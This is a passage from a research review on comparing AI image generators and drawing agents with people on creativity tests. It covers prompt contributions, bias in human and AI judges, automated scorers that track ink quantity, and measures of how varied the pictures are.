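None of these problems is likely to reverse the result for GPT-6 Astra, which had almost double people's average creativity score and also led on recognizability. They matter far more for models such as Claude Sonnet 5, which led people by 0.01. There is good evidence that the best drawing agents of September 2026 outperform a mixed sample of ordinary people on creativity in this task, but that evidence does not extend to trained artists.

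### Current image generators still lack a drawing test against people

No published study appears to have compared people with OpenAI's 2026 image generator GPT Image 2 or Google's Nano Banana models on a drawing test. The most recent such comparison for any image generator is the Stable Diffusion study by Rondini and colleagues.

Researchers have instead compared the new generators with one another. In *Qwen-Image-Bench* (2026), professional annotators scored 18 generators from 1 to 10 on several qualities. GPT Image 2 led on creative generation with 8.78, followed by Nano Banana 2.0 with 8.48, while OpenAI's earlier GPT Image 1 scored 5.10. Generators have clearly improved by these annotators' ratings, but the annotators scored no pictures made by people, so the results don't show whether a person would score above or below 8.78. The generators also rank in nearly the same order on creativity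 as on image quality, so better image quality may explain part of the gain.

In *The Human Creativity Benchmark* (2026), creative professionals compare the outputs of 13 models on advertising, branding and interface design. *Reasoning-Informed Visual Editing* (2026) covers some of the newest systems, including GPT-Image-2.5 Flare and Nano Banana Pro, but tests how well they edit existing images.

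*X Intelligence Issue 9* (2025), from the Singapore University of Technology and Design, reports a partial exception. Researchers there compared original human drawings of animals and logos with the best AI-generated variants. At the top of the creativity range, viewers saw the two as equally creative. The researchers attributed the AI's success to extensive training on familiar subjects, which makes the test easier for a generator than a test with abstract shapes would be. The study also predates the generators of 2026.

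PainterBench tested drawing agents, not image generators, so it cannot fill this gap. But it suggests that a language model could supply the ideas Stable Diffusion lacked.

In *Can Language Models Imagine Without Seeing?*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 14 language models in that role. They asked the models for written plans for pictures and compared the plans in pairs for usefulness, expressiveness and novelty. For a brief about time pressure, an hourglass under storm clouds would count as a cliché, while a subway map whose lines branch into deadlines and whose stations collapse into missed opportunities would be a fresher idea.

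Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 ranked highest overall, but the Chinese model Kimi K2.6 ranked first on novelty. The rankings largely held when Luo and colleagues turned a subset of the plans into images and people judged the images without reading the text. A language model's good ideas can therefore remain good when turned into images, as people's ideas did in the Stable Diffusion study. Luo and colleagues ranked the models against one another, so their results do not show how the plans compare with people's ideas.

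## How much of the creativity comes from the person who writes the prompt?

The person who writes the prompt may do much of the creative work. They can name the subject, set the style and include the twist that makes a picture surprising. When the generator returns several versions, they also choose which one other people see. The subject alone can matter a lot. Rondini and colleagues found that raters scored Stable Diffusion's pictures far higher when the prompt included a participant's idea. A rating of the finished picture cannot separate the person's contributions from the model's.

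Researchers can partly separate the prompt writer's contribution from the model's by running the same prompts through different models. Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024) did this in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*. They gave 1,893 people ten tries each at reproducing a target image, and those using DALL-E 3 got closer than those using the older DALL-E 2. When the team ran the DALL-E 2 users' prompts through DALL-E 3, they got 51% of that improvement. The rest came from DALL-E 3 users adapting their prompts to the model, including by writing prompts that were 24% longer.

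Those longer prompts gave no significant benefit on DALL-E 2, so a better prompt helps only if the model can follow it. The total gain was small, about 0.19 standard deviations. Copying a picture requires little originality, so the even split between model and prompt may not hold for creative work.

### Artists and laypeople using the same generator

Eisenmann and colleagues had artists and laypeople write prompts for the same model, SDXL Turbo, a fast version of Stable Diffusion. In four trials, participants tried to copy a reference picture as closely as possible. In another four, they tried to make a picture that differed from the reference as much as possible in both content and style.

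In the creative trials, each prompt had to begin with the words that gave the reference picture its subject, such as "Photograph of a medieval castle". This rule stopped participants from asking for something else, so they had to find a new way to use the subject. One artist, for example, made the castle a small tattoo on an octopus.

The generator made four variants from each prompt, and the participant had 30 seconds to choose one. It used the same four grids of starting noise for everyone, so identical prompts would have produced identical pictures. Any difference between participants therefore came from their prompts and their choices.

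The team scored the pictures with CLIP, the model Maltese and colleagues used to measure how varied their alien animals were. Its vectors are long lists of numbers, and pictures with similar content or style get vectors that point in similar directions. The cosine similarity of two vectors a and b is

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The top of the fraction multiplies the matching numbers in the two vectors and adds the results. The bottom divides out the vectors' lengths, so only their directions count. For example, the vectors (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) have a similarity of 0.8. Cosine distance is 1 minus the similarity, here 0.2. Similarity to the reference should be high for a copy and low for the creative task.

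Similarity can range from −1 to 1, but the pictures' scores cover only a small part of that range. In the creative task, the four variants from a single prompt had an average similarity of 0.91, and even an artist's pictures from the four different creative trials averaged about 0.63. The differences in the table are therefore larger than they look, though still modest.

| Who wrote the prompts | Copying task | Creative task |
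|---|---|---|
| Artists compared with laypeople | Artists 0.03 closer to the reference | Artists 0.02 further from it |
| GPT-4o compared with laypeople | GPT-4o 0.04 closer | GPT-4o 0.07 further |
| GPT-4o compared with artists | No significant difference | GPT-4o 0.05 further |

The artists' lead remained after the team adjusted for experience with AI tools. It was clearer in the copying task (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.04) than in the creative task (0.002 to 0.04), where the interval nearly includes zero.

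The spread of individual scores gives a better sense of the size of these leads. Participants' average scores in the copying task had a standard deviation of 0.032 among artists and 0.041 among laypeople. If the scores were normally distributed, the chance that a random artist copied better than a random layperson would be

Φ(0.03 / √(0.032² + 0.041²)) ≈ 0.72

The same calculation gives 0.62 for the creative task. Being an artist helped, but many laypeople did better than many artists.

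The team had also expected artists to choose better than laypeople among the four variants, but they did not (p = 0.71). The pictures artists chose still beat the laypeople's by about the same margins as before, because the artists' prompts had produced better sets to choose from. The variants were so alike that skill at choosing could make little difference, so the experiment cannot show how much selection matters to someone who generates a hundred varied pictures and publishes one.

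### A language model writes the prompts

GPT-4o received the same reference pictures. In the creative task, its average lead over the artists was more than twice the artists' lead over laypeople. People, who had far more attempts, still produced the best individual results in both tasks.

The instructions probably helped GPT-4o. The researchers told it to use wordplay and to obscure whatever the opening words named or leave it out of the picture. By their account, they told human participants only that they should aim for different content and a different style, and that negation works badly in prompts. Several of the best human entries succeeded by hiding or transforming the subject, so GPT-4o started with a useful hint that people had to work out for themselves.

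GPT-4o also wrote longer prompts, averaging 201 characters compared with 116 for artists and 103 for laypeople. Among the human participants, longer prompts tended to score slightly better. GPT-4o had the same word limit as people but not their two-minute time limit.

Its pictures were less varied than the artists'. It used the word "vibrant" in 48 of its 80 prompts and repeatedly moved the subject underwater. The team used a single set of instructions for each task, and a wider range of instructions might have produced more variety.

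### Does distance from a picture measure creativity?

Eisenmann and colleagues cite earlier evidence that distance in meaning strongly predicts creative performance on a range of tasks, which gives some support for using it as a measure. Distance also takes little effort to compute, is repeatable, and avoids the disagreements between judges that make panel ratings noisy.

The score covers only part of the definition of creativity, because it doesn't distinguish an inventive picture from a mess that is equally far from the reference. The team tested this by adding random English words to the fixed openings. These prompts scored lower on average than the ones people wrote, but a long list of random words could outscore a short or badly written prompt. No person rated whether the pictures made sense.

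The score also doesn't depend on how common an idea is in the group. If fifty people all moved the castle to outer space, each could still score well. GPT-4o's underwater scenes benefited from this. A human judge who had seen several of them would probably have found the later ones less original.

Another reason for caution is that distance in meaning correlated only weakly with people's creativity ratings in Grassini and Koivisto's image-interpretation test. The copying scores are easier to trust because the whole aim of that task was to get close to the reference. The creative-task scores measure how well someone could steer a generator away from a subject it had been told to draw. That takes both ideas and knowledge of how generators respond to words, and the experiment cannot separate the two.

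### What happened when artists took up the tools

Experiments that last 18 minutes cannot show what people do with a generator over months. Zhou and Lee (2024), in *Generative artificial intelligence, human creativity, and art*, studied this using more than 4 million works by over 50,000 people on a large art-sharing website. They relied mostly on the tags users put on their pictures to identify about 5,800 users who had begun posting AI-assisted work. They then compared the changes in these users' figures after adoption with the changes in other users' figures over the same months.

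People who adopted AI image tools posted about 50% more works in the month they started and nearly double their usual number the next month. The increase later settled at about 25%, according to *Generative AI, Human Creativity and Art*, a summary by Boston University's Digital Business Institute. The share of views that led to a "favorite" from other users also rose, from about 2% before adoption to 3% six months after it.

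The researchers measured novelty separately for what a picture showed and how it looked. For content, one model wrote a caption for each picture and another turned the caption into a vector. For visual style, a third model made a vector from the image itself. A picture's content or style was novel if its vector was far from those of earlier works on the site.

The average novelty of adopters' content fell, while the novelty of their most unusual content rose, though the rise was only marginally significant. Visual novelty fell on both measures. Zhou and Lee describe this as an expanding but inefficient space of ideas. Adopters who explored more novel subjects tended to earn more favorites, and Zhou and Lee conclude that the skills that matter when a machine makes the image are having ideas and filtering the results. However, they saw only published works, so they could not observe the filtering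 itself.

The rise in peak novelty may come from volume alone, since the best of a set tends to improve as the set grows. Zhou, Lee and Gu (2025) tested this explanation in a follow-up, *Who expands the human creative frontier with generative AI*, and largely confirmed it. They studied 31,076 creators from August 2021 to December 2023, again turned captions into vectors, and computed the smallest convex shape that enclosed all of a group's works. For points on a flat board, this is the outline of a rubber band stretched around them. Works at the corners are the most novel because they lie at the edge of everything the group has made.

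AI-assisted creators produced about 2.2% more corner works than similar creators who did not use AI. When the team cut the AI users' output to match the others' number of works, it contained about 2.1% fewer corner works. The AI users' advantage therefore came from volume, and each of their pictures was slightly less likely to break new ground. The team found no sign that working with AI gave people better ideas, only that it let them try more.

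The extra volume did spread the discoveries more evenly among contributors. Among AI users, the top tenth of contributors made nearly 35% of the corner works before the tools arrived and about 23% by the end of 2023. Among non-users, the top tenth's share stayed above 30%.

Both studies are now mainly of historical interest. They cover Stable Diffusion 1.5 and early versions of Midjourney, which people operated by writing and refining prompts themselves, and the site catered to hobbyists more than professionals. People also chose whether to adopt the tools, so someone who was newly enthusiastic might have both tried AI and posted more. The researchers checked for this but could not rule it out completely.

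### The argument that a prompted system is not creative

If people supply the ideas and the generator supplies volume, it seems natural to give people the credit for the creativity. The psychologist Mark Runco goes further and denies that AI can be creative at all, however good its output. Runco (2025), in a review of *The Hard Problems of AI*, accepts that AI can produce things that look original and effective. From this he concludes that the standard definition is too loose, and he adds two requirements:

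- **Authenticity** means honest self-expression. In Runco's view, AI has no self to express.
- **Intentionality** means making choices mindfully, such as deciding to keep exploring instead of settling for the first idea.

Runco also stresses problem finding, the work people do before they attempt a solution. People become interested in something without being asked and redefine the task until it leads to something new. He argues that AI systems can propose scientific hypotheses, but only when someone prompts them. He calls what they produce "artificial creativity" to distinguish it from human creativity.

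In one of Runco's examples, one student hands in a polished assignment that a chatbot may have written, and another hands in rougher work that came from independent thinking. A teacher who looks only at the page will give the first student the better grade, although the second was more creative. Runco cares about this because psychologists want to explain creativity and teach it, and they can learn little about how to do either from a finished product.

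This is a good argument for studying process, but a less convincing reason to reject a comparison of pictures. Judges who score people's drawings never check whether the person was expressing an authentic self or simply wanted to finish. If a drawing cannot count as creative without that information, the scores do not establish creativity in people either.

Prompt dependence is also a weak way to tell people from machines in these tests. A person taking an incomplete-drawing test doesn't find the problem either, since a researcher supplies the shape and asks for something original. Illustrators work from briefs that set the subject, size and deadline, and few people would say that a commission makes their work uncreative. Runco could answer that an illustrator still interprets the brief and cares about the result. That answer depends on the illustrator's inner life, which ratings of pictures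 can't measure.

A comparison with people should account for how much of the idea the prompt already contains. "Draw a whale" specifies the subject, while "Use this shape to make the most original drawing you can" leaves almost everything open. PainterBench gave its drawing agents an instruction of the second kind, so ideas like the turtle and the nesting bird came from the agents rather than from the person who wrote the prompt.

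### When a model supplies the ideas

Language models can now do the part of the work that image generators could not. GPT-4o did it in Eisenmann and colleagues' experiment, and Luo and colleagues found that good written plans from language models could remain good when turned into images.

*Exploration vs. Fixation* (Wen, Phung and colleagues, 2025) describes HAICo, a design tool that suggests ideas for a picture before it generates an image. It draws them from distant subjects such as mythology, historical events and internet culture. For a poster urging students to spend less time on their phones, it suggested the "Interrupting Cow", a meme built on interruption. In a test, 24 people each used both HAICo and ChatGPT, and the posters they made with HAICo were more novel and more diverse.

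Evidence from writing supports this. Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content*, gave some writers story ideas from a language model. Readers rated those writers' stories as more creative, especially when the writers were less creative to begin with, but the stories were also more alike.

Critics can reply that a person is still behind the idea. HAICo's developers told its model to look for remote connections and found that this made its ideas more diverse. But an instruction this general doesn't supply a specific idea, such as a cow. Teachers give students similar advice, and we don't usually credit them with every idea the students then have.

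Having a language model rewrite a person's prompts does not always help. In Jahani and colleagues' experiment, a third group used DALL-E 3 while GPT-4 rewrote their prompts without their knowledge, and this erased 58% of the newer model's advantage. GPT-4 added details and sometimes changed the meaning, which hurts when the goal is to match a particular picture. In an open-ended task, the same additions might count as ideas.

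### Model alone, model with a novice, model with an artist

These positions lead to different comparisons. Someone who agrees with Runco would not test a model against people. To them, high ratings for a model working alone would show that its pictures resemble creative work, and the interesting question would be how much of a person's creativity comes through when that person uses the tool. Someone who judges creativity by its products can test a model alone against people, provided that both get the same brief and the prompt contains no idea from a person. On this view, a generator and the language model that supplies its ideas can be tested as a single system.

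If a novice using an AI image model makes a picture that matches an artist's drawing, the model has closed a gap in what the two people can make, but the result does not show what the novice or the model could do alone. Measuring the model's contribution requires comparing novices who have it with novices who don't.

*The Double-Edged Roles of Generative AI in the Creative Process* compared design students with students from other subjects, then tested professionals. In the first experiment, 192 students designed a poster, with AI available for finding ideas, for carrying them out, for both or for neither. Three professional designers who did not know the purpose of the study rated the results. AI raised the creativity of the early drafts about equally for both groups. At the execution stage, it helped only the students from other subjects. Design students who used AI for execution took 57%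 longer than those who worked without it and showed no significant gain in creativity.

The second experiment tested 120 professional designers with a newer generator, Midjourney 6.1. Those who used it only to find ideas produced drafts that scored 2.7 points higher for novelty on a seven-point scale. Their lead narrowed to roughly 1.6 points after everyone refined their work, if the estimates for the two stages are added together. Those who used it only for execution had no significant gain and spent about 15 minutes longer. Session videos showed them making more revisions, which the researchers attribute to a conflict between how the generator works and how the designers usually work.

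An artist using a model does not always produce better work than an artist alone, and the result depends partly on how hard the artist works. In *Better Technology, Worse Motivation*, Chen, Gong and colleagues (2025) found in an experiment with professional illustrators that AI sped up early progress on a picture but reduced the reward for continued effort. Many of the illustrators responded by accepting lower final quality to save time, so the average quality of their AI-assisted work may understate what an illustrator and a model could make together if the illustrator kept going.

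## Can human judges and AI judges be trusted?

Almost every comparison of people's pictures with AI's depends on ratings, and human and automated judges make different mistakes. People tend to rate a picture lower if they believe AI made it. Automated judges can give higher scores for the wrong thing, such as the amount of ink on the page.

### What people prefer when nobody names the source

In *Human perception of art in the age of artificial intelligence* (2025), van Hees, Grootswagers and colleagues paired 50 lesser-known paintings by famous artists with 50 DALL-E 2 pictures in similar styles. The prompts named an artist and a type of picture, such as "Paul Cezanne style still life painting". One group of 127 students chose the picture they liked more in each pair, without knowing that AI had made any of them. A second group of 137 students knew that each pair contained an AI picture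 and tried to pick it out.

The first group preferred the AI pictures (d = 0.48), and the second group did better than chance (d = 0.31). Here d is the number of standard deviations between the students' average score and the 50% expected from guessing. If the scores followed a normal curve, about 68% of the first group chose the AI picture more than half the time, and about 62% of the second group scored above chance.

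The AI pictures that the first group liked most were often the ones the second group found easiest to detect (a correlation of 0.42 across the 50 pairs). Something in those pictures seems to have made them both attractive and recognizable as AI. Neither brightness, contrast, nor the students' knowledge of art explained the link.

The study measured liking rather than creativity, and the researchers prompted DALL-E 2 to imitate, which is close to the opposite of originality. They also hand-picked the AI pictures from several per prompt and showed all the pictures at 200 by 200 pixels, which probably hid many flaws.

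How often people detect AI images depends on the pictures. In *Interpretation of AI-Generated vs. Human-Made Images*, Velásquez-Salamanca, Martín-Pascual and Andreu-Sánchez (2025) showed 161 people 24 AI images from three generators and eight human-made images from a stock library. People correctly identified 78% of the human-made images and 61% of the AI images, but only 54% of the AI portraits. The 71 participants with a background in visual work did slightly better than the others on AI images (62% against 60%) and clearly better on human-made ones (83% against 75%). The generators dated from March 2024, so images from newer ones may be harder to detect.

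A much larger test ran on the blog Astral Codex Ten in late 2024. More than 11,000 readers tried to tell which of 50 pictures were made by people (24) and which by AI (26), and the median reader got 60% right, according to *Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026). The AI pictures were not typical, because the organizer expanded the set from a planned 40 after AI artists sent in so many exceptionally good ones, as described in the blog post *How Did You Do On The AI Art Turing Test?*

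These tests used finished paintings and photo-like images, and the nearest evidence for line drawings is older. In *What is human?*, Daniele, Di Bernardi Luft and Bryan-Kinns (2021) asked visitors to an art installation to tell human drawing strokes from AI ones, and in most cases the visitors did better than chance. The human and AI strokes differed in symmetry, but the researchers argue that symmetry alone did not explain the visitors' success. Raters could have noticed similar signs in PainterBench, where GPT-5.6 Luna often surrounded its subject with symmetrical ornament.

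### What a label does to the same picture

In experiments that label pictures as made by a human or by AI, people usually prefer the ones labeled human, even when the label is false. To separate the effect of the label from that of the picture, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Where does the bias begin?*, generated 200 paintings with Google's Gemini 3 Pro Image. They had more than 240 people try to tell these from human paintings, and kept 94 that people could not identify as AI more often than chance.

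In the first experiment, 65 people saw these paintings in pairs, one labeled as human work and the other as AI work, and rated how much they liked each. Other participants saw the labels swapped, so each painting appeared equally often under both. People liked the paintings less when the label said AI. AI had made all of them, so a difference between human and AI work can't explain this result. Because people saw both labels together, they may have been raising their ratings of the "human" painting as much as lowering their ratings of the "AI" one.

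In two further experiments, the bias was much smaller when people had to remember a four-digit number while looking, which left them less capacity to think about the painting. The bias also shrank when a description of about 30 words helped people find meaning in the work. Wang and colleagues conclude that the bias comes mainly from reflection rather than first impressions. If so, PainterBench's raters, who spent under seven seconds on each drawing, were less prone to it than a slower panel would be.

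The size of the effect depends on what people are judging. *Bias Against Artificial Intelligence in Visual Art* (De Rooij, 2025) combined the results of experiments in which people knew or believed that AI had played a part in a work. Knowing or believing this had a small negative effect on emotional responses (94 effect sizes from 27 studies) and sensory responses (16 from six studies), and a moderate negative effect on responses to do with meaning (49 from 26 studies). A creativity rating is partly a judgment of the idea, so the effect on it is probably closer to moderate.

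The effect also varied widely between studies, partly with the participants' age and the style of the art, and de Rooij doubts that it is a fixed feature of how people respond to AI art. In PsyPost's *Bias against AI art is so deep*, de Rooij says the effect seemed particularly strong in online studies. That is a concern here because Rondini and colleagues and the PainterBench team both recruited their raters online.

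People's beliefs about creativity can also affect how they respond to art. PsyPost's *Artworks are perceived as less creative and aesthetically valuable* describes four experiments with false labels. In one, participants found a painting less creative when it was labeled as AI work. In another, the label reduced awe only among people who believed strongly that creativity is unique to humans.

### When blind judges guess

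Hiding the source does not remove this bias if judges form their own beliefs about who made each picture. Suppose that believing a picture to be AI-made lowers its rating by b. If judges suspect a share p_AI of the AI pictures and a share p_human of the human ones, the comparison is biased against AI by

b × (p_AI − p_human)

If judges suspect both kinds of picture equally often, the bias cancels out, however large b is. At the 60% accuracy of the blog test, they would suspect about 0.6 of the AI pictures and 0.4 of the human ones. A moderate label effect is 0.5 standard deviations by the usual convention, so AI pictures would lose 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 standard deviations relative to human ones. With the shares from Velásquez-Salamanca and colleagues, 0.61 and 0.22, they would lose about 0.20. Both figures are probably too high for a study that never mentions AI, because the people in these tests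 were looking for AI pictures.

In PainterBench, a bias of this kind would only have made the agents' lead of 0.88 standard deviations look smaller. The instructions also told raters that "the artist" had completed each shape, which would have encouraged them to assume the artist was human. In the Stable Diffusion study, the bias would have worked in the same direction as the result, so the researchers needed to rule it out.

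This is why Rondini and colleagues ran their Turing-style test, which they think makes it unlikely that guessing biased the ratings. The article reports only that the generator passed, and the numbers are in a supplement.

A test with few judgments can easily miss a real ability to detect AI images. With 100 independent judgments, the 95% margin of error around 50% accuracy is about 10 percentage points, so judges with a true accuracy of 60% could appear to be guessing. With 1,000 judgments, the margin is about 3 points.

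If judges guessed with 60% accuracy and this went undetected, the main result would still hold. The resulting loss of about 0.10 is far too small to explain why the Self-Guided pictures scored 0.83 below the artists' drawings. But if the units of the creativity score are close to standard deviations, the loss is larger than the non-artists' lead of 0.07 over the Human-Inspired pictures, so guessing could account for that lead.

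Judges' guesses also depend on how much they like a picture. After the blog test, readers named their favorite of the 50 pictures, and Chen and colleagues analyzed the 9,152 who had also judged whether that picture was human-made or AI-made. Of these readers, 76.6% called their favorite human-made, while other readers called the same pictures human-made 54.6% of the time. The gap was 22.1 percentage points after adjusting for the reader and the picture. It appeared for all 50 pictures and was about as large for AI pictures as for human ones.

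Disliking AI art did little to stop readers from choosing it or mistaking it for human work. Those with the most negative opinion of it chose an AI image as their favorite 47% of the time, compared with 60% for those with the most positive opinion. But in every opinion group, between a third and two fifths of readers chose an AI favorite that they believed a person had made.

People may enjoy a picture more because they think a person made it, or they may take their enjoyment as a sign that a person made it. Readers chose their favorites after judging all the sources, so either explanation is possible. Chen and colleagues also reanalyzed an experiment in which 230 people rated poems before guessing who wrote them. Each extra point on a seven-point scale went with an 11.5-percentage-point rise in the chance of guessing "human". This fits the second explanation better, but the researchers say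 such data cannot fully separate the two.

This undermines the common check of asking raters at the end which pictures they thought were AI-made. Raters will tend to name the ones they liked least, even if suspicion never affected their ratings. It is better to have a separate group guess the source, as van Hees and colleagues did.

Suspicion that a picture is AI-made can distort ratings even when judges detect AI no better than chance. If judges mistake a brilliant AI picture for human work and a dull human drawing for AI work, they mark down only the drawing. The average ratings for AI and human pictures may stay fair, but the gap between the best and worst pictures grows.

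### GPT-4o as a judge

Rondini and colleagues also used GPT-4o as a judge. They prompted it to act as a person taking part in an online rating task and gave it the same instructions as the human raters. It rated each of the 1,000 pictures 30 times, without any information about who had made them.

GPT-4o gave higher scores than people did, and its scores differed much less between categories. It scored the Self-Guided pictures significantly lower than the others, but its scores for human and AI pictures did not differ significantly overall (p = .15). It rated the Human-Inspired pictures highest for originality and curiosity, whereas people rated the artists' drawings highest on every scale.

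Its ratings also agreed weakly with people's. Across the 1,000 pictures, the correlations ranged from 0.13 for originality to 0.44 for the scale with the strongest agreement. The article identifies that scale as aesthetics in the results but as vividness in the discussion.

The significance tests in the article show that it was vividness. To compare two correlations, the researchers transformed each one with

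z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

and divided the difference by its standard error, which for 1,000 pictures is √(2/997) ≈ 0.045. They report that aesthetics and originality differed by 3.26 standard errors. If the correlation for aesthetics had been 0.44, the difference from originality's 0.13 would have been 7.6 standard errors. With vividness at 0.44, the reported tests imply about 0.31 for liking, 0.27 for aesthetics and 0.19 for curiosity, which is the order that the discussion gives.

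Individual people are noisy judges too, and even professional designers often disagree about AI-made work, so a correlation of 0.13 needs a human benchmark. The formula for the reliability of a panel can be rearranged to give the agreement between single raters:

r = R / (k − (k − 1)R)

For originality, the panel's average scores had a reliability of R = 0.80 with k = 30 ratings per picture, which implies a reliability of about r = 0.12 for a single rating. One rater's scores would therefore correlate with the panel's average at about √(0.12 × 0.80) ≈ 0.31. GPT-4o's correlation with that average was 0.13, even after averaging 30 of its ratings, so it was a worse judge of originality than one randomly chosen panel member. For vividness, it was slightly better than one person, with a correlation of 0.44 against 0.38.

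GPT-4o's judgments improved greatly when the prompt included four examples. For each rating, the researchers gave it four randomly chosen drawings, one from each category, along with one person's rating of each. Its correlations with people rose to between 0.57 and 0.68, and it ranked the four categories in the same order as people did. By the same arithmetic as before, a judge that correlates with the panel at 0.6 on originality is equivalent to about six human raters.

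The November 2025 preprint tested only a prompt without examples and concluded that GPT-4o "failed to mirror humans in their creativity appraisal". Adding examples to the prompt overturned much of that conclusion before the paper reached the journal.

Rondini and colleagues argue that GPT-4o learned from images paired with descriptions, which teach a model what a picture shows but not how people value it. This would explain why it did better on vividness than on originality. They think the examples gave GPT-4o a human frame of reference, much as a human idea in the prompt improved Stable Diffusion's pictures.

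A simpler explanation for part of the gain is that the examples gave GPT-4o some of the context that human raters had. Each rater saw 120 pictures and could learn what a weak or strong drawing looked like in this set, while GPT-4o without examples apparently had nothing to compare a picture with.

The model may also have learned from the examples that pictures that look like the Self-Guided ones score badly, since every prompt included one and people had rated them low. It would then reproduce the human ranking without judging creativity, and the method would fail on pictures from a different generator. Nobody has tested the prompt with examples on such pictures.

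AI judges need to be blind to the source as much as people do. *The human-authorship halo* (Haverals, 2025) tested this with prose, using Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a book that retells one short story in many styles. Authorship labels shifted people's judgments toward texts labeled as human by 13.7 percentage points, and AI models' judgments by 34.3 points. In a second study, 14 models judged texts written by the same 14 models, and the bias averaged 25.8 points. Haverals suggests that the models learned a human bias in training. These results count against the idea that AI judges favor AI work, at least for writing with visible labels.

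### Scorers that follow the ink

Automated scorers usually learn from human responses that people have already rated, as Bianchi and colleagues describe. Such a scorer can agree closely with people on new responses of the same kind but still fail on other kinds.

AuDrA's scores matched people's ratings less closely when the drawing task changed, even though people made all the drawings without AI. The correlation was 0.80 on new drawings from the kind of task AuDrA had trained on, but 0.49 on drawings that began from outlines of familiar objects.

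Dalumura Hettige and Oppenlaender then ran AuDrA on the drawing agents' work and compared its scores with a count of inked pixels. The two correlated at 0.86 for the agents' drawings and 0.69 for human drawings. AuDrA's scores for the agents' drawings therefore largely reflected how much ink they contained.

Human ratings had a correlation with ink of only about 0.4, nearly the same for both kinds of drawing, so ink was no better a sign of creativity in the agents' drawings than in people's. More likely, the agents' drawings looked so unlike AuDrA's training data that ink was one of the few familiar cues left. Every model's drawings averaged at least 1.9 standard deviations further from the human corpus, on a measure of visual distance, than a typical human drawing.

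The team built its own scorer, ViDrA, on DINOv2, a vision network that turns a picture into a vector. ViDrA compares the vector of a new drawing, x, with the vectors xᵢ of 11,075 human drawings that people had rated:

score(x) = Σ wᵢ exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²)

The exponential is close to 1 when two drawings are very similar and falls toward 0 as they become less alike. Training sets the weights wᵢ so that the scores fit the known ratings, with a penalty that discourages extreme weights.

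ViDrA beat AuDrA on human drawings, with a correlation of 0.86, but like AuDrA, it did not carry over fully to agent drawings. On those, its scores had a correlation of 0.75 with people's ratings and 0.77 with the amount of ink. The team then kept the vision network and refitted the weights to people's ratings of the agents' drawings, calling the result ViDrA-adapted.

| Who drew | Ink compared with people's | People's rating | AuDrA | ViDrA | ViDrA-adapted |
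|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | +98% | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.78 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | +137% | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | +130% | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.62 |
| Claude Opus 5 | +268% | 0.56 | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.57 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | −19% | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.43 |
| People | | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.39 |

AuDrA would have named Claude Opus 5 the most creative of the 14 models, but people ranked it eighth.

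To test whether the adapted scorer would work on a new model, the team set aside all 150 drawings by one model, fitted the weights to the other 13 models' drawings, and scored the ones set aside. They repeated this for each of the 14 models. The scores correlated with people's ratings at 0.83, and at 0.84 when the team set aside one starting shape at a time instead. Both figures are close to the best possible, because the panel's reliability was 0.80 and even a perfect scorer would be expected to correlate with its ratings at only √0.80 ≈ 0.89.

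The test was a little easier than judging a new model, because the set included closely related models for several of the 14. When the team hid Gemini 3.8 Flash, for example, the scorer could still learn from Gemini 3.7 Flash. The adapted scores still correlated with ink at 0.64 to 0.70, depending on the analysis, so the scorer relies on ink more than people do.

Researchers should therefore validate a scorer on the kind of picture it will judge before they use its results. They need people to rate a sample from every source in the comparison, because a scorer that works well on human drawings may not work well on AI drawings. ViDrA-adapted has passed this test for black lines of fixed width that agents drew with one set of commands, but not for Stable Diffusion's imitation pencil sketches.

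The averages need checking as well as the correlations. An otherwise accurate scorer that added 0.2 to every AI drawing would still rank the AI drawings perfectly, but it would get their comparison with people wrong. ViDrA had a smaller bias of this kind. It overrated people's drawings by 0.11 and GPT-5.6 Luna's by 0.23, which widened the gap between them from 0.20 to 0.32.

Some published findings depend on scorers that had not passed such a test. AuDrA contributed to the software's ranking in *Pencils to Pixels* and produced Liu and colleagues' scores. PainterBench's side experiment on whether Luna benefits from seeing its canvas used the unadapted ViDrA, so part of the gain it found may come from extra ink.

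## Are the pictures new, and do they vary as much as people's?

Judges rate pictures one at a time, so even a perfectly reliable panel can miss that a model keeps drawing the same thing. Suppose ten people each turn a semicircle into a picture, and a model does the same ten times. The model draws a snail every time, with the semicircle as its shell, and the snails are so well drawn that judges give each one 4 out of 5. The people draw two turtles, two umbrellas, a hill, a hat, a bowl, a sunrise, an igloo and a ladybird, and average 2.4. The model gets the higher average rating, even though its ten pictures show only one idea and the people's show eight.

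Researchers can measure this difference by sorting the pictures by subject and dividing the number of different subjects by the number of pictures. This share is 1/10 for the model and 8/10 for the people.

They can also avoid sorting by having a neural network turn each picture into a vector and averaging the cosine distance over all pairs, as the ten-word test does with words. For n pictures with vectors v₁ to vₙ, the mean pairwise distance is

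D = 2 / (n(n − 1)) × Σ (1 − cos(vᵢ, vⱼ))

where the sum runs over every pair. Ten pictures make 45 pairs. Suppose two drawings of the same subject are 0.1 apart and drawings of different subjects are 0.6 apart. All 45 of the model's pairs show the same subject, so D = 0.1. Only two of the people's pairs do, so D = (2 × 0.1 + 43 × 0.6) / 45 ≈ 0.58.

| | Model | People |
|---|---|---|
| Mean rating | 4.0 | 2.4 |
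| Share of distinct categories | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Mean pairwise distance | 0.10 | 0.58 |

Both measures have weaknesses. The share of distinct categories tends to fall as a set grows, because subjects run out, so the sets must be the same size. It also gives the same score, 0.2, to nine snails and one fish as to five snails and five fish. The distance depends on which features the network responds to. Two people's snails may be far apart only because one person has a shaky hand, while a model's drawings of different subjects may be close together because they all use precise arcs. Neither measure accounts for quality, so ten different scribbles would score well on both.

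### Snails, robots and "cosmic" drawings

PainterBench's results are similar to the snail example. Dalumura Hettige and Oppenlaender ran every trial separately, so a model never saw its earlier drawings. GPT-6 Astra, which had the highest creativity ratings, drew a snail in 36 of its 150 trials (24%). Claude Sonnet 5 drew a face in 39% of its trials, and Mistral Large 3 drew a robot in 50%. GPT-5.6 Luna used the word "cosmic" in 61% of its titles.

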